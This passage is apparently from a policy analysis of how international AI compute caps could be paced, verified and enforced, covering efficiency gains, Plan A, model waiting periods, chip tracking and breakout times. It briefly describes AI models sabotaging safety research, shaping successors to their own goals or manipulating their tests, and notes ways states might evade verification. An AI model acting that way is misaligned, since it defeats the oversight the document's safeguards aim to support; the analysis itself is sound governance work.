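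Undated stages are easier to accept, but Scher and colleagues argue that delay would be risky. AI chips will spread to more places, and governments may build secret data centres. Companies may also train a model that is dangerous just to run. If that happened before the fourth stage, a cap on training would come too late, and governments would also have to control how people used existing models.

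### How a fixed cap loosens by itself

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If training becomes r times more efficient each year, a run of C FLOP after t years can do what originally took

C × rᵗ

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a run at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could, after three years, match a run that took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to divide the cap by 3 every year, lowering it to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP by the end of the third year.

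| Efficiency gain per year | What a 10²⁴ run matches after 3 years | After 5 years | Cap needed after 3 years to hold capability constant | Time until a 10²² run matches the first 10²⁴ run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.2 years |
| 9-fold | 7.3 × 10²⁶ | 5.9 × 10²⁸ | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 2.1 years |

A constant cap therefore loosens gradually without anyone deciding that it should. At the threefold annual rate, the cap would loosen 243-fold over Finke's five years, before the parties had approved any condition for relaxing it. Under MIRI's numbers, after a little more than four years, a run small enough to need no approval could match the largest run permitted at the start.

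Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better training methods as well as the size of training runs. They call this regrettable but necessary, since home computers would otherwise eventually be enough for dangerous AI. If the restrictions reduced the yearly gain from better methods from threefold to 1.2-fold, the cap would in effect loosen only about 2.5-fold in five years. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which would make the restrictions narrower than they sound. The restrictions would still stop much ordinary computer science, and their boundaries would be harder to define than a limit on the number of calculations.

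A cap would probably slow the gains somewhat even without a research ban, because companies need large experiments to find out which methods work at scale. Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold on its own. A discovery of that size would put a schedule that lowers the cap threefold every year nearly two years behind.

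### When progress changes speed

The threefold estimate predates the doubling in Anthropic's pace that METR reported in November 2026. METR attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research. If training efficiency also improved twice as fast, two years of gains would take one year, and the yearly gain would be ninefold instead of threefold. A 10²² run would then match the original 10²⁴ run after about two years, before the MIRI treaty's first review conference.

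Ninefold is probably too high, because METR measured how well models do at clearly specified tasks, and some of the improvement comes from using more compute rather than using it more efficiently. But the assessment suggests that a cap schedule based on the 2024 rate would now be too loose.

OpenAI supplied further evidence the same month when it published the pretraining loss of its successive models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR calculated from this record, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Progress that a planner extrapolating the earlier trend would have expected to take a year now took less than two months. The record covers one company's models, tested on that company's own code, and nobody knows how much practical ability a given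 fall in loss brings.

A planner's error grows each year. If a schedule assumes one rate and the real rate is different, then after t years the cap is wrong by a factor of

(real rate ÷ assumed rate)ᵗ

A schedule that assumes threefold annual gains when the real rate is ninefold is 27 times too loose after three years. If the real rate is only 1.5-fold, the schedule is eight times too strict, and companies forgo useful models for no benefit in safety.

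The members of the Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar problem by adjusting dates and amounts without new ratification. Likewise, the MIRI draft would let its technical body change many of the treaty's detailed definitions unless the Executive Council vetoed the change. Either the United States or China could use that veto to block the tightening of a cap that had become too loose.

Another answer is to limit the result of training instead of the compute used. thezvi reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI asked other companies to publish the same record of loss and proposed using it as a measure for pacing. Governments could then agree that the loss may fall by no more than a set amount each year, however a company achieves it. This limit would not weaken as methods improved, but a company could comply and still make its models more capable in later stages of training, which the measure doesn't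 cover.

### Plan A and the year 2040

Plan A also limits capability. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario of what the United States and China should do, with predictions of what would follow. In the scenario, according to the AI Futures Project's announcement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. The Japanese technology site ITmedia summarises the path in ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*:

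| Years | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to stop developing new models for a time. People go on using existing ones. |
| By 2030 | Most of the world's countries join a consortium to manage AI development. |
| 2030–2035 | AI becomes more capable in steps, up to the level of top human experts. |
| 2035–2039 | The ceiling stays where it is while researchers work on alignment. |
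| From 2040 | Governments loosen the limits once they are confident of safety, and AI develops into superintelligence. |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the ceiling would rise by the same amount at the same time in both countries. Companies would train and run their models in data centres that the other country could audit. By the mid-2030s, very large numbers of AI systems as able as the best human scientists would work on alignment inside guarded buildings.

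Plan A differs from MIRI's draft mainly on how long it would be safe to wait. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons to finish within a decade or two. Agreements between rivals tend to collapse. A country might hide about 1.5 per cent of its chips, and the AI Futures Project estimates that these would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. Better chips and methods would eventually let small laboratories train dangerous models.

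If an agreement has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing in any year, its chance of surviving is about 77 per cent after five years, 60 per cent after ten and 36 per cent after twenty. An extra decade of safety research has to be worth the greater risk of collapse. Scher and colleagues think it could be, because they doubt that a short pause would be enough to solve alignment. They also point out that leaders could end a long halt early if the work went better than expected.

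The years in Plan A are not deadlines. Astral Codex Ten says that 2040 is there for the sake of the story, and that if the AI systems advising governments needed until 2100 to be sure of safety, governments should wait. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, described a scenario in which the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

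The starting date looks even weaker, because Kokotajlo's median estimate in the interview was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, before the deal in the scenario begins. The AI Futures Project needed a concrete timeline for its story and would like governments to act sooner. It also puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent.

#### Who decides?

Plan A requires the American and Chinese governments to make many joint decisions, including how fast to raise the ceiling, when AI has reached the level of top experts, and when alignment is good enough to go on. An essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan gives them no procedure for making these decisions. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while in use. Chinese regulators think this is safe, but American regulators want a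 ban. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other by telephone until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

The critic argues that international agreements are supposed to replace this kind of contest with rules. Plan A's lack of a procedure for settling disputes matters more because the plan would let each country destroy the other's AI data centres if it accepted losing its own. Before agreeing to that, a government would want to know how the two sides could settle a dispute without such destruction. The critic also thinks the omission is deliberate, since China and the United States would each reject any procedure that let other countries outvote it.

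A member of the Plan A team replied in the comments that they had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better design. The member argued that making all AI research public and having governments handle disputes case by case would still be better than a secret race. The critic answered that the lack of structure could keep governments from signing. Radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air, but the warning of dangerous AI might come from a panel of experts who disagree.

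Kokotajlo compares the arrangement he wants to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, rather than a treaty that leaders sign before going home. Officials who talk constantly can settle small questions quickly. But the wartime allies had a common enemy, and their cooperation broke down soon after its defeat.

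The critic is right about the timetable. If the American and Chinese governments disagreed in 2035 about whether AI had reached the ceiling, Plan A's calendar would not specify what they should do next. The McCloy–Zorin principles of 1961 also made each new stage depend on a review of the last, without providing a way to settle a dispute over the review.

### Waiting periods for each new model

Some proposals set a clock for each model instead of one calendar for everyone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest four rules that the United States could impose on its own companies. They worked them out in less than a week and call them tentative:

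- The government could temporarily forbid companies to improve their frontier models, for example by making them spend all their compute on serving customers.
- It could require minimum shares of compute, such as 70 per cent for serving customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety work, so that they gained little by disguising other research as safety.
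- It could let companies use a model for AI research only if they had finished training it some months earlier, perhaps nine.
- It could set a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would estimate for each company.

The first rule is a stopgap, and Lifland and colleagues would choose only one of the second and third. They think the fourth is best in principle because it would reward companies for choosing safer methods. The choice of number matters, because a company that stayed just under their example limit of 1 per cent existential risk per month would run a total risk of about 11 per cent over a year.

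The nine-month rule is meant for when AI systems start to do most of the work of building their successors. If a company finished a new model every three months, its researchers under the rule would always be using one three models behind. Lifland and colleagues expect this to slow the acceleration of AI development. It would also delay when a model could sabotage safety research or shape the next model to suit its own goals.

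Amodei wants Congress to impose a shorter wait of 60 to 90 days. With a new model every three months, a 90-day wait would keep researchers about one model behind. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would keep them behind for only the first two weeks after each new model.

A wait of this kind becomes stricter when progress accelerates. If models improve twice as fast, a nine-month gap contains as much improvement as eighteen months did before. A constant compute cap instead becomes looser as progress speeds up. Lawmakers can also write a waiting rule without forecasting the speed of progress, which is a considerable advantage over a calendar for the 2030s.

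But a waiting period would still let companies train and sell larger models. It would only delay the automation of AI research until a model capable of it was nine months old. Companies may also argue over when training ends, because they keep adjusting a model for months after its main training run. A legal definition would have to choose one point in that process.

An American rule would not bind Chinese companies, but Lifland and colleagues think it would still slow them, because they learn partly from the outputs of American models and would have weaker ones to copy or steal. Kokotajlo has come to think that the United States should regulate first and then invite China to match it. Acting first avoids the waiting that held up the North Korean deals, but it works only if China's progress depends on America's as much as Lifland and colleagues believe. If Chinese companies can advance by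 themselves, each month of American restraint reduces the lead that Washington could bargain with.

### The case for dates and the case for conditions

Besides fixed dates and progress in safety, Finke graded several other ways to decide when a cap should loosen. Sovereignty means how much freedom a government keeps.

| What loosens the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
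| Only the consent of all parties | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that let one party leave | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| The creation of one global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

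Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. A fixed date therefore does best on verifiability and precedent, the two qualities Finke considers least important. Finke still includes a fixed date in the recommendation because nobody has yet written a condition that would be accurate in practice. Governments that distrusted each other might rank verifiability first.

Supporters of fixed dates can point to how hard it is to write a test for safety. Finke describes an experiment in which Zou and colleagues (2025) paid people to make an AI system produce harmful output. After a total of 3,000 hours of work, no tester had succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If an agreement had made the first test its condition for relaxing the cap, the parties would have relaxed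 it because of a result that public testers soon overturned.

Other conditions have similar weaknesses. One database that Finke cites lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, with 211 attributed to malicious actors, so a year with few incidents might mean only that criminals had been less active. It would also be little evidence about models more capable than those the cap allowed. An expert council could judge the danger directly, but Finke expects a survey of American and Chinese experts today to produce contradictory answers and no clear majority.

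The first argument for tying limits to conditions rather than dates is that little is known about how long alignment will take. Kokotajlo said in an interview that a decade would probably not be enough for human researchers to solve it by themselves. He found it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person. Negotiators could not choose a sensible year from that range. Kütt and Mian could roughly estimate that dismantling warheads would take ten years because they could count the warheads and the workshops, but there is no way to count the discoveries that alignment still needs.

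Conditions also give companies a reason to work on safety, because they have to solve the problem to get the cap raised. Under a fixed date, a company can ignore safety research and wait. Even if companies aim only to meet the wording of a condition, a well-chosen condition would make that work useful. For example, if a company had to explain a model's behaviour before training a larger one, some of its research on explaining models would probably be genuine.

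A limit can start, as well as end, when a condition is met. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress argue against slowing AI now. They propose that the government define thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and give any company that crosses one incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. This avoids a slowdown that turns out to be unnecessary, and Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the harm. Scher and colleagues would reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a company may cross the threshold before anyone measures it. The faster progress that METR found makes this more likely, because regulators have less time between measurements.

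Either method needs a rule for what happens if the parties disagree when the scheduled date arrives. Under Finke's proposal the cap lapses, and under MIRI's it stays. A government that prefers the default has little reason to compromise. The government most confident of winning a race, today probably the American one, would prefer that the cap lapse, while the one that gains most from holding its rival back would prefer that it stay.

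Scher and colleagues mention a stronger default that negotiators could build into hardware. Manufacturers would put locks on new AI chips so that the chips worked only while several governments kept approving their use. If one government withdrew, the others could stop approving its chips. The default would then be a halt, and no government would need to trust another's promise to stop.

A default could also lie between a permanent cap and no cap. If companies had enough chips by the fifth year to train models with 10²⁷ FLOP, ending a 10²⁴ FLOP cap then would allow training compute to rise a thousandfold at once. If the cap instead tripled each year that the parties failed to agree, the same increase would take more than six years, and they could keep negotiating in the meantime. The replacement tables of the Washington Naval Treaty were also meant to bring battleship building back gradually.

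## Whether an AI schedule could be verified and enforced

Verifying an AI agreement would take steps similar to those used for the INF Treaty, with computer chips in place of missiles. But most of the chips would stay legal, because a compute cap forbids only one use of them, and satellite photos cannot show whether chips are being used that way.

### Counting the chips

A baseline declaration for AI would list how many chips each country has and where they are. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

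Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* uses data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. Much of the remainder probably has traceable owners too, which leaves about a million chips, or 5 per cent, unaccounted for. But Epoch AI had located the data centres for just 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

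Governments with declarations and intelligence services should do better. The AI Futures Project estimated how much compute China could hide if it began diverting chips a year before a deal and the United States monitored competently. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the project, puts the result at between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute, hidden without "unambiguous evidence of violation". That would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 of today's 20.2 million chips. The world would have many more chips by the time of the deal in the scenario, and the comment gives a median of 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power). The project says it is still very uncertain about these figures, and that its members had different intuitions about them.

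Satellites can help find hidden sites, but only large ones. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look unusual for a building of its size. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all the smaller ones. These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. *How to Catch a GPU* cannot rule out that a government could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if it tried.

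For this reason Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Inspectors would visit each declared site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Inspections could start immediately if governments allowed them.

Alternatively, each chip could report its location by answering signals from servers around the world. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Governments could then check locations without visits. But anyone who extracted the secret key inside a chip could make another device answer in its place, so manufacturers would first have to make chips much harder to tamper with.

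### Telling training from serving users

The same chips can train a model or run a finished one for customers, so inspectors at a data centre would have to establish what the calculations were for. Inspectors at Votkinsk had a similar problem telling SS-20 missiles from SS-25s, but they could X-ray a railway wagon.

One method is compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of the work its chips do, and inspectors verify enough of it to show that the remaining chip time is too short for a forbidden training run. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that 27 million H100-equivalents could do about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, or 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP per chip per day. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the maximum in MIRI's draft treaty, would take about 9,000 chip-days.

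A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 3.65 million chip-days a year. To rule out one run above MIRI's cap, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.7 per cent of those chip-days. If the cap were 10²⁷ FLOP, as two other proposals suggest, a forbidden run would occupy the whole data centre for about two and a half years, so fairly rough records would be enough to rule it out.

Inspectors could verify the register by rerunning a random sample of the declared jobs. If an operator spread a forbidden run over 100 falsely described jobs and inspectors reran 5 per cent of all jobs, they would have about a 0.6 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of missing every false one. But the operator would have to hand over its code and data, so the reruns would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order".

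They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Chips constantly exchange large amounts of data during training, but a chatbot's answers contain very little. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code.

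This method also works better for a high cap than for a low one. A group of 128 H100s could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten weeks, but would need almost two centuries for 10²⁷. MIRI's draft would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, so the largest unmonitored group would take about a year and a half to reach 10²⁴.

Several small sites could also train one model together over the internet. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with as few as 5,000 chips might have to be monitored because of this. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that such an operation would be very unlikely to stay secret. MIRI is defending its own treaty proposal, and the conclusion depends on the treaty's other controls being in place.

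Governments would also worry about what inspectors might learn, which is the transparency–security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described. A data centre may hold a company's trade secrets or do work for an intelligence agency. To protect such information, *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes putting devices in each data centre to record what the chips do. A separate data centre, whose equipment both sides had examined, would check the records and report only whether the operator had followed the rules.

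### Research that needs eight chips

A cap on compute becomes less effective as training methods improve, which is why MIRI would restrict research as well. Researchers are much harder to monitor than data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half were developed with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s fit in one server, and Scher knows of no way to find every such server in the world.

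A covert laboratory would have more trouble testing its ideas at large scale. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to learn which are worth using. Large experiments are easier to detect, though nobody has publicly established how much large-scale testing frontier research needs.

Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms for verifying a research ban, including some that would only help to prevent violations. Eight are aimed at secret projects, and Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective of these. A government could offer asylum to informants' families and pay the informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does with 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. International search warrants are another option. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of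 any site at short notice, but no member has ever done so.

Twelve more apply to companies known to have the necessary skills, which would have to declare themselves. Inspectors might work full time in their offices, as American nuclear regulators have done at power plants since 1978. An AI system could also read a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Both sides would have to be sure that nobody could trick the system and that the company had shown it all the code.

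Of the remaining eight, five concern the use of declared chips and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Under one of the five, inspectors would review the code of every large training run on declared chips and reject any run that used a new method. A secret laboratory might still make discoveries, but it could apply them only on whatever chips it had hidden.

Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate also depends on people doing the research. Once AI systems can do it, a covert project needs chips and a copy of a capable model but hardly any experts, so there are fewer potential informants. But governments could monitor AI systems closely without the legal objections that monitoring people would raise. Scher also warns that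 governments could misuse these methods to repress opponents or stop legitimate research.

### What exists now

Most of the technical methods for verification are not ready. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. They made several worst-case assumptions, including that training spread across many sites would work well. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary of its plan, the verification technology would take one to two years to develop, and about ten years would remain before a country could build up computing power that nobody could track.

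| Method | What it would show | When it could be used |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras at declared sites | That declared chips stay in place | Now, if governments admit inspectors |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Whether secret projects exist | Now |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the groups cannot train a large model together | After small changes to existing equipment |
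| Tamper-proof processors added to existing chips | What each chip is doing | Less than two years to design and test, then installation (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Trusted data centre and recording devices | That an operator follows the agreed rules | Within five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |
| Review of training data for banned improvements | That nobody is improving models through better data | After more research, with no estimate |

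If governments began the five-year effort in January 2027 and Finke's five-year cap started on the same day, the cap would expire at the end of 2031, just as governments became able to verify it properly. Scher and Thiergart point out that governments don't have to wait, because more physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors also don't need to know anything about the software to confirm that an operator has switched its chips off. Switching them off would be expensive, though, because the chips couldn't serve customers either.

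Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, compared verifying limits on AI with verifying three kinds of nuclear agreement. Baker concluded that, with certain preparations, the AI case would be no harder than problems governments had already managed. The comparison covered AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips, so it is less reassuring about small projects.

### How long a breakout would take

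To apply the timely-detection rule, suppose that a dangerous model takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, that inspectors need 12 months to find a secret project, and that governments need another six to stop it. The rule then holds if training takes the cheat more than 18 months. The table gives training times from Epoch AI's conversion, for three sizes of secret project and three possible amounts of compute:

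| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10²⁸ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25 years | 30 months | 3 months |
| 100,000 | 30 months | 3 months | 9 days |
| 1.5 million | 2 months | 6 days | Less than a day |

Only three of the nine cases give governments enough time. A project with 1.5 million hidden chips, the median quoted in the comment on Plan A, would finish too early in all of them. A member of the AI Futures Project replied to the comment that this figure does not yet allow for detection, so a real project would probably have fewer chips.

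The result depends most on how much compute a dangerous model requires. In 18 months, a project with 10,000 H100s, about the largest that satellites might miss, could do about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a dangerous model requires more than that, the project could not train one in that time. But the requirement falls as methods improve. At the threefold annual rate, a requirement of 10²⁸ FLOP would drop to 6 × 10²⁶ in about two and a half years. Ninefold annual gains would shorten that to 15 months, while a research ban that held gains to 1.2-fold a year would lengthen it to about 15 years.

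Faster inspection does much less. If governments cut detection and response from 18 months to nine, they would gain less than eight months at the threefold rate. A schedule for AI therefore depends heavily on controlling research, which is also the hardest part to verify. In a reply under the same post, another member explains that Plan A restricts research heavily but lets legal compute grow because new methods spread to covert projects and chips do not.

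More efficient chips also make hiding easier. *How to Catch a GPU* assumes about one kilowatt for each H100. Epoch AI extrapolated the trend in chip efficiency and calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, or about 0.27 kilowatts each. At that rate, a site just under the 10-megawatt limit could hold about 36,000 H100-equivalents.

Some of the simplifications make cheating look faster than it would be, because a real project would also need time for experiments, failed runs and putting the finished model to use. The AI Futures Project estimates that hidden chips would take more than a decade to give a country a decisive advantage. That is much longer than the times in the table, presumably because it includes this extra work and because rivals would still have nearly all the world's chips. Governments may have years if the fear is that a rival will pull ahead, but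 the training time is the better guide if the fear is that people will lose control of a single model.

A country could also break out of the agreement openly. Tom Davidson, quoted in the Plan A post, calls the growing stock of legal chips "dry tinder", because a government that left the agreement could quickly put them to forbidden use. Performing 10²⁸ FLOP would take a little over three days with 27 million H100-equivalents, the size of Epoch AI's imagined American national project. Other countries would know immediately, but a four-month notice period would not help against a government that ignored it, and only a response prepared in advance would be fast enough.

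### Sanctions, chips and strikes

Economic sanctions are too slow for the shorter times in the table. The United States and China can veto ordinary UN sanctions against themselves. A procedure like snapback would avoid the veto, but Russia and China do not accept the sanctions it restored on Iran.

Withholding chips would hurt a country whose own chip factories are behind, and the United States already withholds some chips from China. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the second-tier H200, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the limits again, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

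A threat to withhold chips loses force if the chips are already withheld. Washington could offer to sell more of them as a reward for compliance, but inspectors would then have more chips to track. Export restrictions also push Chinese companies towards the work that is hardest to verify. Chan's *Written Testimony* to a House of Representatives committee describes how companies short of chips have turned to more efficient methods, while China tries to build almost every part of the chip supply chain at home. If China succeeds, withholding chips will stop working as a penalty, and inspectors will no longer be able to rely on a few foreign manufacturers to count China's new chips.

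Under Plan A, each country could respond to open breakout by destroying the other's data centres, without waiting for a vote or for sanctions to take effect. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models such attacks, varying how much of a country's compute they destroy, whether they continue and whether they also hit chip production. The results depend heavily on these choices. If a country with 27 million H100-equivalents lost 90 per cent of them, it could still train a 10²⁸ FLOP model in about a month. After losing 99 per cent, it would need about 11 months.

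The same analysis calls attacks on AI infrastructure an extreme escalation, and argues that the country behind in the race, currently China, has the stronger motive to carry them out. The threat of an attack deters only if the other side believes it. A president may be willing to attack after an open breakout, but probably not over a disagreement about the register of one data centre.

### Who judges the evidence

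Presidents and ministers decide how to respond to the evidence inspectors produce, but *How to Catch a GPU* ends its analysis at detection. The AI Futures Project's estimate of hidden chips counts those that China could divert without leaving unambiguous evidence. American officials might still notice missing shipments or unusual construction, and would then have to decide whether these justified a crisis with China.

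In several of the older cases, such as Germany in the 1920s, governments had enough evidence but failed to respond effectively. The United States spent six years objecting to Russia's banned missile, which is longer than most of the breakout times in the table.

With AI, experts may not agree on what the evidence means. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, all research is public, so more inspection would not have settled the regulators' dispute over AI that keeps learning while in use. The Americans object because their safety checks rely on testing a model before people use it, and because the method would help any secret project.

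### Whether the two sides need to trust each other

Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that both governments fear the same catastrophes, such as losing control of AI systems that copy themselves. They could therefore agree in advance on warning signs, and on which work would slow or stop when the signs appeared. The signs might include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models trying harder to manipulate their tests, or an unusual rise in the use of chips.

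These steps are condition-based, so companies could try to keep their measurements just below the agreed level. But deciding on the steps early would leave politicians less to argue about once a warning came. Wagman accepts that verification will never be perfect, and asks only that cheating be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice. In Gan's model, complying became the better choice at a 32 per cent chance of timely discovery. That threshold would be higher for a government that expected more from winning.

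The American defence-policy institute NIPP (2026) argues, by contrast, that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. It says American companies would obey the rules because American courts enforce treaties, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. NIPP compares this with Germany after Versailles and Soviet nuclear arms control.

The objection is strongest for research. Scher counts whistleblowers among the best verification methods, but a Chinese researcher who reported a secret state project would risk much more than an American one. The objection is weaker for large data centres, which satellites can see in either country. The historical comparison is mixed, since Germany cheated but the Soviet Union destroyed its INF missiles on time. China could make the same accusation in return because, as Wagman points out, Beijing has no way to know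 that an American laboratory has not continued in secret.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not limited it. At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which match closely.

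Before the summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Xi called for keeping AI under human control. Afterwards, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A government that believes it has such a lead has little reason to accept a cap.

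On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would also cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen nine days later, they agreed that a human should always be involved in launching a major military operation. Bessent said this would not affect the competition between the two countries. The agreement sets no date and provides for no inspections, and a rival would find it very hard to check whether a person or a machine had made a military decision.

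The incident channel could still shorten the response time in the detection rule, since a government that notices something strange can ask about it the same day. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their long-range missiles.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States also use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. Neither was among the topics Bessent listed in November. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.
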